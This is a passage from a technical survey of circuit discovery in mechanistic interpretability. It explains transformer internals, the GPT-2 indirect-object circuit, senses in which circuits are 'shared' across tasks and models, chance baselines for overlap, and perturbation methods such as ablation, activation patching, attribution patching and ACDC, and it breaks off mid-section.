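# Finding Shared Circuits Across Neural Networks by Perturbing Activations

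## Circuits, perturbations and the meanings of "shared"

A circuit is a small set of a neural network's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out some task. Researchers find circuits mostly by perturbation, which means changing the numbers inside a running network, one part at a time, and observing the output. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by its internal computations. Most of it now concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's chat assistants.

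After finding a circuit for one task in one network, researchers may ask whether the network uses the same parts for other tasks and whether other networks have them too. Papers that report such overlap tend to call the circuit "shared", but the word has at least four different meanings in these papers.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that could come next. One example is GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters that circuit researchers often study. Its input could be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to ...".

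Each token first becomes a list of 768 numbers. This list is the initial value of the residual stream, a running sum with a separate copy at each token position. Twelve layers then add to it, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP block.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query at the current position and compares it with a key from each position up to that point. These comparisons produce weights that sum to one. The head then adds a weighted average of the "values" at those positions to the residual stream. A head at the last word, "to", can put most of its weight on "Mary" and so move that name to the position where the model has to answer.

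An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a much longer list, whose entries are the neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 768 numbers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

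What makes this design convenient to take apart is that everything adds up. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream as the sum of all that has gone into it. After three layers, leaving out some rescaling steps, that is

h₃ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + (Attn₃ + MLP₃),

where h₀ is the original list for the token. A researcher can take out one head's contribution, put something else in its place, and let the later layers compute with the altered sum. The number or numbers that a part produces on a given input are its activation, and any part that one can perturb separately counts as a component.

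### The indirect-object task

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the best-known circuit study of a language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. They scored the model by its logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, which had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

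Later measurements disagree. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran 300 prompts and found that the model's next word was the right name 79.7% of the time. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) reports that the model scores the right name above the wrong one in only 57% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. The studies used different prompts, but a model that outputs the right name 79.7% of the time must score it above the wrong one at least that often, so Xu's figure looks like the outlier.

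One can solve the task by finding all the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads for each step. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. Including some supporting types, the circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads.

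Formally, a circuit is a subgraph of the network's computational graph, whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. To see what their circuit does alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with an average over similar sentences that had three unrelated names. Replacing an activation with an average, zero, or another uninformative value is called ablation. A related technique, activation patching, replaces a component's activation with the one it takes on another chosen input.

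The definition leaves many choices to the researcher. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks intact in their main experiments, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are knocked out, so their circuit of 26 heads also includes every MLP block. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance, and they accept that which subgraph this is depends on the method.

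### Why correlation is not enough

Perturbation is needed because a neuron can track a task without the network using it for that task. It takes much less computation to run the network on many sentences, record every neuron, and keep the ones that become active when the task comes up. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, treat this sort of observation as a source of hypotheses, which interventions then have to test.

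This can happen when the neuron responds to something that merely accompanies the task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared GPT-2 small's internal features on the 61 indirect-object prompts it got wrong and the 239 it got right. (These features are directions in the residual stream found by a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, rather than individual neurons.) One feature was about 56 times more active on the failures. It responded to the word "keys". In 45 of the prompts the object changing hands was "the keys", and the model failed on 93.3% of those. Removing the feature did not fix the failures. Accuracy on the 45 prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. This is evidence against the explanation suggested by the feature's label, that the model fails because it takes "keys" to mean cryptographic keys.

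A component can also act after earlier ones have already determined the answer. In Pythia 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, Xu picked out the five heads that most resembled name-movers because they attend to the correct name at the end of the sentence. Ablating them raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, while ablating a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 82. Xu concludes that the earlier heads have already determined the answer by the time the name-mover lookalikes attend to it. This may slightly understate the lookalikes' role. Ablating five S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 33 points, but ablating them together with the lookalikes lowered it by 53, so the lookalikes do seem to contribute something once the S-inhibition heads are gone.

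A third problem is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If such a neuron is active during a task, it is not obvious which of these it is responding to.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks neurons, which it defines as single coordinates of a head's output, by a correlational score and a causal score. The correlational score is how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about what kind of prompt the model is reading. The causal score is how much the log-probability of the right answer drops when the neuron is set to zero. The two rankings can differ because the correlational formula doesn't include the model's output. Activation and causal effect differ sharply in the late layers of a vision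 transformer, where *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that the most strongly active features work against the correct class.

### Four claims that go by the name of sharing

The simplest claim is reuse across tasks, meaning that the same components serve two tasks in one network. Both circuits use heads from the same network, so there is no need to match heads between networks. But a shared head may not do the same job in both tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two things that may change with the task: which facts in the prompt a shared head responds to, and how its output affects later components.

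Survival describes sharing between a network and a changed copy of it, such as a later stage of training or a version fine-tuned on new data. Head 6 of layer 4 in the copy started as head 6 of layer 4 in the original, so researchers can match the two by position and test whether the head still matters.

A head's position within its layer can't be used to match it to a head in a separately trained network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, even for two models with the same design and training data. Claiming that components of two networks play the same role therefore requires a rule for matching them, and finding the right rule is itself a research problem. Trott lists five candidate criteria: what the components do, how deep in the network they sit, when in training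 they appear, how they connect to other components, and what region of weight space they occupy.

These criteria can give different answers. Trott took four small Pythia models, each trained nine times from different random starting points, and looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. They emerged at about the same moment almost everywhere, after roughly a thousand training steps or two billion tokens. Where they sat in the network varied considerably more. (Trott measured only attention patterns and says that these cannot establish function without further tests. Xu's lookalikes show why.)

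The last claim is that two networks run the same algorithm with different parts. This requires only that both go through the same steps, and a step that one head performs in one network may take twenty in another. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three language models of three to four billion parameters that saw some labeled sentences and then had to label a new one, with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar" as the labels. In all three, middle-layer heads write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label, and later heads look up the labels whose class matches the new sentence. The heads that do this differ from model to model. The writing is also spread across many heads. No writer head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and knocking out six of the named ones has no more effect than knocking out six random heads from the same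 layers. It therefore probably makes little sense to match individual heads between models.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, give an example where one claim holds and another fails. They followed the indirect-object circuit of Pythia-160m through 300 billion tokens of training. Head 6 of layer 4 began acting as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. At each checkpoint they also used perturbation to measure how much of the model's performance each step of the procedure accounted for. The share for the heads at the final step stayed above 70%, and no step's share changed dramatically when individual heads joined or left the circuit.

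So the algorithm persisted even though some of its components dropped out. Comparing only the lists of heads at the two checkpoints would have wrongly suggested that the model had changed its method. Tigges and colleagues warn that this may not hold for harder tasks, which allow more than one good procedure.

### The universality hypothesis

The broadest statement of sharing predates the work on language models. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, who were studying image classifiers, made three claims about neural networks that they called speculative. The third was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This combines two of the separate claims above, that circuits recur across tasks and that they recur across models. Their circuits were also finer-grained than the ones Wang and colleagues later drew. The nodes were features, often single neurons, and the edges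 were the weights between them.

They described their evidence as anecdotal. They had found neurons that detect curves, and neurons that detect boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four image models of different designs. They also recognized that a correlation between neurons in two networks would not show that the neurons detect the same feature, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector will be active on many of the same pictures.

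The hypothesis has since split into two forms. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They judge that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support the weak form. The evidence for the strong form comes mostly from measures of similarity between representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. Small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, once looked like a counterexample even to the weak form. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds a common geometry beneath these networks' apparent differences and treats the question as open again.

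Researchers disagree partly because they examine different parts of the network. In an MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons are meaningful units. The 768 coordinates of a residual stream have no similar special role, and two training runs can store the same information along different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that features are universal only up to a rotation. Two runs appear to have learned different things when compared coordinate by coordinate, but their features line up after a suitable rotation.

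### Measuring overlap, and how much to expect by chance

When two circuits are subsets of the same list of components, the usual measure of sharing is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. It is 0 when the circuits have no components in common and 1 when they have exactly the same components. Tigges and colleagues used it to compare circuits between training checkpoints and found that circuits tend to be more stable in larger models.

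The raw overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Suppose two sets each contain a random fraction p of all components. A given component is in both sets with probability p² and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The ratio of these probabilities gives an expected overlap of about p/(2 − p), the value that *Average Jaccard Index of Random Graphs* (2023) derives for the neighborhoods of points in a random network. This is 5.3% for p = 10% and 0.05% for p = 0.1%. An overlap of 5% is therefore about what chance would give if each set holds a tenth of the components, but a hundred times the chance level if each holds a thousandth.

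The choice of unit changes the chance baseline just as much. The indirect-object circuit has 26 of 144 heads, and two random sets of that size overlap by about 10%. Wang and colleagues also count the circuit as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, and two random sets of that size overlap by only 0.55%. The baseline also depends on how researchers build the sets. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) calculates it for sets of units that are in one set but not in another, where p(1 − p) replaces p.

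An average also doesn't measure spread. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna et al., 2025) uses the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the exact probability that two random sets of fixed size share a given number of members. For two sets of 26 heads out of 144, the expected number in common is 4.7, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Nine shared heads, a Jaccard overlap of 21%, would be about 2.4 standard deviations above that expected number. Unequal circuit sizes also limit the overlap. If one circuit has 10 components and the other has 100, the overlap cannot exceed 10%, even when the larger contains all of the smaller.

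All of this assumes that chance means picking components uniformly. That assumption makes the overlap in most comparisons look more meaningful than it is, because some components matter for nearly everything a network does. Low overlap can also mislead. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for one copying task, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had visibly different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core common to most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

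## How replacing an activation measures a component's importance

The measured overlap between two circuits depends on how researchers decide which components to count. To test a component, they replace its activation with another value, and their choice of value partly determines which components look important.

A made-up network with two components is enough to show this. Let their activations be a and b, and let the output be

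y = 2a + b.

On the input of interest, the "clean" input, a = 3 and b = 2, so y = 8. On a contrasting "corrupted" input, a = 1 and b = 2, so y = 4. The outputs differ by 4, and the aim is to find the component responsible.

### Zeros, averages and noise

Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. On the clean input, zeroing a lowers y from 8 to 2, and zeroing b lowers it from 8 to 6. This makes both components look important, even though b is 2 on both inputs and so can't be why the network responds to them differently. Zeroing b lowers y only because it removes the constant that b adds.

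Replacing an activation with zero can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the task. If a neuron's activation is normally near 5, the later layers have learned to work with values near 5 and may not work properly when given 0. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats a warning from earlier work that zeroing can break a model even when the component is unimportant.

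Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of inputs. Over the two inputs above, a and b both average 2. Replacing a with its average lowers y from 8 to 6, and replacing b with its average changes nothing, so b's constant value no longer counts toward its importance. The result depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over similar sentences, which keeps whatever those sentences have in common. Averaging over ordinary web text would remove that shared information too.

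Replacing activations with zeros can give similar results to replacing them with averages. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used both methods to remove circuits for six tasks from five language models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they picked the neurons. This is reassuring about removing whole circuits, but it doesn't show whether the two methods would rank individual components in the same order.

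Another option is Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve. In the best-known version, often called causal tracing, researchers add noise to the input rather than to the component under study. They apply it to the embeddings (the initial lists of numbers) of the key words, such as "Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer produces "Paris". They then put back one clean activation at a time and see which ones bring the answer back. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) caution that with slightly less noise than the original study used, the model may still get the answer right, leaving nothing to restore.

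Resampling takes the replacement from a run on another real input, so the later layers receive a value that the component sometimes produces. In the example, replacing a with its value from the corrupted input lowers y by 4, while doing the same for b changes nothing.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is resampling with a carefully chosen second input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and the researcher records the output. In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run, and all later layers recompute. If the model now answers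 "Paris", that component carried the information that mattered. (The saved value normally comes from the same network. In cross-model patching it comes from a different one.)

To compare components, researchers put the effect on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Each term is the output measure, such as the logit difference, in one of the three runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

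In the example, putting the clean value a = 3 into the corrupted run gives y = 8 and a score of (8 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 1. Putting in the clean value of b gives y = 4 and a score of 0. So a accounts for the whole gap of 4 and b for none of it, even though zeroing b had lowered y by 2. These results are consistent because zeroing b measures how much it adds to the output, while patching b measures how much it contributes to the difference between these two inputs.

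The corrupted prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation finds those that handle the language. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching will find components that distinguish the two politicians. It will miss any component that identifies the answer as a country, because its output is the same on both prompts.

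The choice of replacement activation could change how much overlap a researcher measures between circuits, even for the same network and tasks. If many tasks need a general-purpose component, it will tend to appear in all of their circuits under zero ablation, but may appear in none of them when the researcher patches between closely matched prompts.

### Restoring a clean value or inserting a corrupted one

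The three runs above restore a clean value in a corrupted run, which researchers also call denoising. The reverse, called noising, inserts a corrupted value into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behavior back, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it. In the network y = 2a + b, denoising a raises y by 4 and noising a lowers y by 4, so the two effects are the same size.

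When components interact, restoring a component and corrupting it can give different measures of its importance. Suppose the output is right only if components A and B are both right. In a corrupted run, restoring A alone does not fix the output, because B is still wrong, but in a clean run, corrupting either one breaks the output. If the output is instead right when at least one of them is right, restoring either one fixes it, but corrupting only one has no effect, because the other is still right.

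Heimersheim and Nanda point out that transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on the output of an earlier head behaves like the "both" case, while backup heads behave like the "at least one" case. When researchers ablate a name-mover head in GPT-2 small, other heads that had been doing little start to copy the name instead. In one earlier measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would show only about 30% of what the component normally contributes.

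A component's depth in the network also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the neuron's clean activation is enough to bring "Prize" back, because that activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring only the head fails because "Peace" is still missing. In the other direction, inserting a corrupted activation at either the head or the neuron breaks the behavior. Two studies of this model could therefore report different lists of components because they patched in opposite directions.

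Path patching, a narrower variant, lets the changed activation reach only one chosen later component. Unlike ordinary patching, it can show whether component A affects the output directly or only through component B.

### How much the corruption and the metric matter

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of these choices in 2023, using two GPT-2 models and several tasks. They compared adding Gaussian noise to the key words with replacing those words with similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum".

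An earlier study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL used noise and concluded that the important MLP blocks were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Using noise, Zhang and Nanda reproduced this peak in importance around layer 16, but it was barely visible when they used word replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's mechanism in addition to removing information, and they found some evidence for this in the indirect-object task. On clean prompts, the name-mover heads of GPT-2 small put 58% of their attention on the right name. After word replacement, the pattern was the same but with the two names switched. After noise, the heads put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name-movers.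 This recovered the full logit difference after word replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). They called this evidence tentative, but it fits the general worry about activations that never occur in training.

The choice of output measure also affected which heads were detected. GPT-2 small has two "negative name-mover" heads that make the right answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured the probability of the right name, a harmful head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to meet that threshold. The probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so the head had to lower it almost to zero. They missed one of the two heads with this measure but detected both with the logit difference, which can fall without limit.

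The choice of which words to corrupt also changed the result. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name-movers when they altered the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every version of the method found all three when they altered the first mention and the other name instead. They recommended corrupting prompts by replacing words, measuring the effect with the logit difference, and trying several choices of which words to corrupt.

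Heimersheim and Nanda note that the logit difference also has a weakness. The corrupted model usually favors the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower that answer's logit and improve the difference without restoring anything. Checking the two logits separately exposes this.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Each patch needs its own run of the model, so the number of runs quickly becomes unmanageable. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them one at a time would take 2.7 billion runs for one pair of prompts.

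Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Write M(a) for the output measure as a function of one component's activation a, with the input held fixed. Patching changes a to a′, and its true effect is M(a′) − M(a). For a small change, a curve is close to its tangent line, so

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a.

The last factor is the gradient, the rate at which M changes as a changes. If the activation is a list of numbers, one multiplies each entry's change by its gradient and adds the products. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes the gradient for every activation in the network in a single backward pass. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* and estimated that it would be 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2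 XL.

The estimate is exact for y = 2a + b because the gradient with respect to a is 2 everywhere, and multiplying it by the change in a gives 2 × 2 = 4. Real networks aren't linear, and Nanda found the estimates decent for small activations, such as the outputs of single heads, but poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

### Where the tangent line fails

Suppose a component has output y = ReLU(a − 2), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. On the clean input, a = 3, so y = 1. On the corrupted input, a = 1, so y = 0. Replacing the clean value with the corrupted one changes y by −1.

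At a = 3 the gradient is 1, so the estimate is (1 − 3) × 1 = −2, twice the size of the true effect. At a = 1 the output is flat, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0. A researcher who took the gradient on the corrupted input would conclude that the component has no effect.

Missing an important component is worse than overrating an unimportant one, because researchers can catch overrated components by checking the top of the list with real patching. Kramár and colleagues recommend this check and describe two common causes of misses. One is a saturated attention head, which already puts nearly all its weight on one word. Small changes to its query hardly move that weight, so the gradient is close to zero even though a large change would redirect the head. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

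The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, making it −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results.

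Integrated gradients, a technique first developed for scoring the importance of inputs, replaces the gradient at one end with its average along the straight path between the two values:

(a′ − a) × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂a evaluated at a + t(a′ − a) dt.

This equals M(a′) − M(a) exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 as a falls from 3 to 2 and 0 as it falls from 2 to 1. Its average is ½, and multiplying that by the change in a, −2, gives −1, the true change in M.

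A computer has to approximate the average from a few points. Hanna and colleagues use five evenly spaced points, including the clean end. Here the points are a = 3, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.4. The gradient is 1 at three of them, so the estimate is −1.2. Li and Subramani also use five points but include the corrupted end instead of the clean end, which would give −0.8.

The version most circuit studies use makes a further approximation. Computing one component's exact effect requires moving its activation along its path while holding everything before it fixed, then repeating this for every component. Hanna and colleagues instead blend the two prompts' embeddings and run the whole model on each blend, which yields gradients for all components at once. But every activation in the network then shifts together, so the result is no longer guaranteed to equal the effect of patching any single one. They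 call the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), where the edges are the connections between components that it scores. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits chosen by EAP-IG reproduced the model's behavior at least as well as circuits chosen from a single gradient.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), takes a different approach to unreliable gradients. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the activation difference by a coefficient, but it computes the coefficient with modified rules for the backward pass. These rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a network's output backward over its parts so that, ideally, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

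In a transformer, RelP's main change is to treat certain quantities as constants in the backward pass. The rescaling step before each block divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, and RelP holds that divisor fixed. For a neuron's nonlinear function σ(x), it uses the ratio σ(x)/x instead of the slope. Where a network multiplies two signals, RelP halves the gradient through the product to avoid counting the same contribution twice.

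The ratio helps with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that GPT-2 uses. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. At x = −1 its slope is about −0.08, so the gradient implies that raising x to 1 would lower the output by 0.17, but the output actually rises by 1. The ratio at x = −1 is about 0.16, which implies a rise of 0.32. This is too small but has the right sign. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same, so relevance patching makes the same errors as attribution patching in the example above.

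Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with real patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. For attention heads, attribution patching was often already accurate, and in GPT-2 small it did slightly better than relevance patching, at 0.979 against 0.962. Relevance patching did better on Qwen2-7B, the largest model they tested, but its correlations there were only 0.55 to 0.62.

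### Costs, and the errors that remain

The table gives the approximate number of passes needed to score N components on one pair of prompts. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation | N + 1 | 0 |
| Activation patching | N + 2 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance patching | 2 | 1 |
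| Integrated gradients on blended prompts, m steps | m + 1 | m |
| Integrated gradients for each component, m steps | m × N | m × N |

Real patching takes only 146 forward passes for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The errors in the estimates are worth accepting mainly for single neurons, for connections (GPT-2 small has 32,491 between heads and MLP blocks), and for large models.

Attribution patching's errors can be large. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured them for the five components with the largest true effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small, one head of the indirect-object circuit ranked 7th by real patching and 27th by attribution patching.

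They trace most of the error to curvature in the network after the patched component and add the next term of the Taylor series:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ δ · ∇M + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in activation, ∇M the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. If M = a² and a goes from 3 to 1, the gradient gives 6 × (−2) = −12, the second term adds 4, and the sum is the true change of −8. The correction needs one extra backward pass for each component. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1-8B it cut the error from 20% to 8%, and splitting the path into five steps cut it to under 4%. In Pythia-410M, where the activation changes were large, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error.

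None of the attempted fixes helped much on factual recall. On Pythia-410M, the error was 69% with attribution patching and 64% with either the five-step correction or ten-step integrated gradients for each component. This is odd, because the last two methods should both approach the true effect as the steps get finer. Since they level off at the same error, they may be computing something slightly different from the patch they are meant to estimate.

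Researchers can also learn the errors from a few real patches. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in a small demonstration on GPT-2 that four components accounted for 80% of the error. They also found that the estimates for many components on the same prompt were wrong in the same direction. Their method runs real patches on a small sample of components and adds the median error to the estimates for all the components it hasn't measured. It then uses its remaining real patches on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using every real patch on the components with the largest estimates. The gain was bigger for effects averaged over many prompts. On factual recall, corrections learned for each head on earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in these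 averages.

The choice of estimate can greatly change the resulting circuit. Li and Subramani scored the same models and tasks with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. Some of the disagreement may come from the setup, since Li and Subramani computed the relevance scores from the corrupted side and averaged the EAP-IG gradients along the whole path. Still, an overlap between circuits found by different methods can't be treated as a fact about the tasks.

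### A score without gradients

The method in *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) needs no backward pass. It scores each MLP neuron by multiplying two numbers: how strongly its output weights push toward one answer over another, and how much its activation changes when the prompt changes.

The first number comes from the weights alone. Let d be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logits of one set of answer words relative to another set, and let wₙ be the list of numbers that neuron n adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. The score is

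Iₙ = (d · wₙ) × Δaₙ,

where Δaₙ is the neuron's change in activation between the original and the altered prompt. If a neuron adds 0.5 to the logit difference per unit and its activation rises from 1 to 4, it scores 1.5. A neuron that changes a lot but has no weight toward either answer scores zero, and so does one with a large weight that doesn't respond to the change. The sign shows whether the neuron's change moved the output toward the answer or away from it. (Over several prompts, Liu and colleagues take the root mean square, which keeps only the size.) This differs from ranking neurons by their sensitivity to input noise, which takes no account of what the neurons do to the answer.

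The formula closely resembles attribution patching, but d · wₙ covers only the direct route from the neuron to the output. The gradient used in attribution patching also covers the routes through later layers. A neuron that affects the output only through later heads could therefore score close to zero.

The method also assumes that the neurons' contributions add up. Liu and colleagues tested this on 105 pairs of neurons in four models. In Qwen3-4B, the effect of removing two neurons together differed from the sum of their separate effects by about 2% on average, counting only neurons whose individual effects were large enough to measure. They acknowledge that the test can't detect interactions when a behavior is spread over many neurons with tiny effects. They treat the ranking as a list of candidates to confirm by ablation and patching, which seems right for a score that requires two forward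 passes per prompt.

### Noise in every layer at once

Some methods perturb activations for purposes other than finding components. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) add Gaussian noise to every layer's output in the same run, repeat the run many times on the same input, and record how often the network predicts each class. They worked mostly with image classifiers.

With a little noise, the result describes the input. A typical picture of a horse keeps its label under noise that turns an unusual one into a "bird" or an "airplane". With a lot of noise, the input stops mattering. Ren and colleagues prove, for networks with ReLU layers, that each layer's activation splits into two parts:

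ã = σv + r.

Here σ is the strength of the noise, v depends on the random draw and the weights but not on the input, and r has an upper limit that doesn't depend on σ. As σ grows, σv becomes much larger than r, so the predictions follow a distribution that is the same for every input and depends only on the trained weights.

That distribution can tell us about the whole network. Ren and colleagues tested classifiers with a backdoor, meaning that someone had poisoned the training data so that a hidden trigger makes the classifier predict a chosen class. Under heavy noise, most of these networks predicted that class on the vast majority of runs even without the trigger, while normal networks spread their predictions over many classes. The effect was weaker in vision transformers.

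Adding noise to every component at once can't show which one is responsible for a change in the output. In the network y = 2a + b, independent noise with variance σ² on both activations gives y a variance of 4σ² + σ² = 5σ². Someone who measures only this total can't tell how much each activation contributed. Heavy noise also erases the difference between a clean and a corrupted input, so its effects can't be linked to a particular task. Ren and colleagues also added noise to one layer at a time, and found that noise in early layers concentrated the predictions on a few classes while noise in deeper layers spread them out. Locating a circuit would require perturbing single components, with noise low enough that the input still affects the output.

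## From important components to a circuit, and whether that circuit is unique

Patching, or an estimate of it, gives every component a score. To turn scores into a circuit, researchers must find which components pass information to which others and decide how many to keep. The usual procedures can return different circuits from the same network, even when every score is exact.

### Working backward from the output

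Path patching tests a single route through the network. Wang and colleagues used it to build the indirect-object circuit. Testing how one head affects a later component takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the original and the corrupted sentence and save the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, with the head's corrupted activation inserted and every other head frozen at its original activation.
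3. Record the activation that the later component would have had in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, change only the later component to its recorded activation, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route that passes through one of them. The MLP blocks still recompute, so routes through them count. Wang and colleagues started at the output, found the heads that affect it most, then looked for the heads that affect those, and continued toward the input.

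*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the procedure into a formal way of stating where in a network a behavior is located. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares circuits across languages, cautions that path patching shows only which heads are important, so other methods are needed to work out what they do.

### Pruning one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this backward search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network as the circuit H. It visits the components from output to input and tries to cut each one's incoming connections, one at a time. To cut a connection, ACDC replaces its value with the one from the corrupted prompt, while the rest of H carries clean values.

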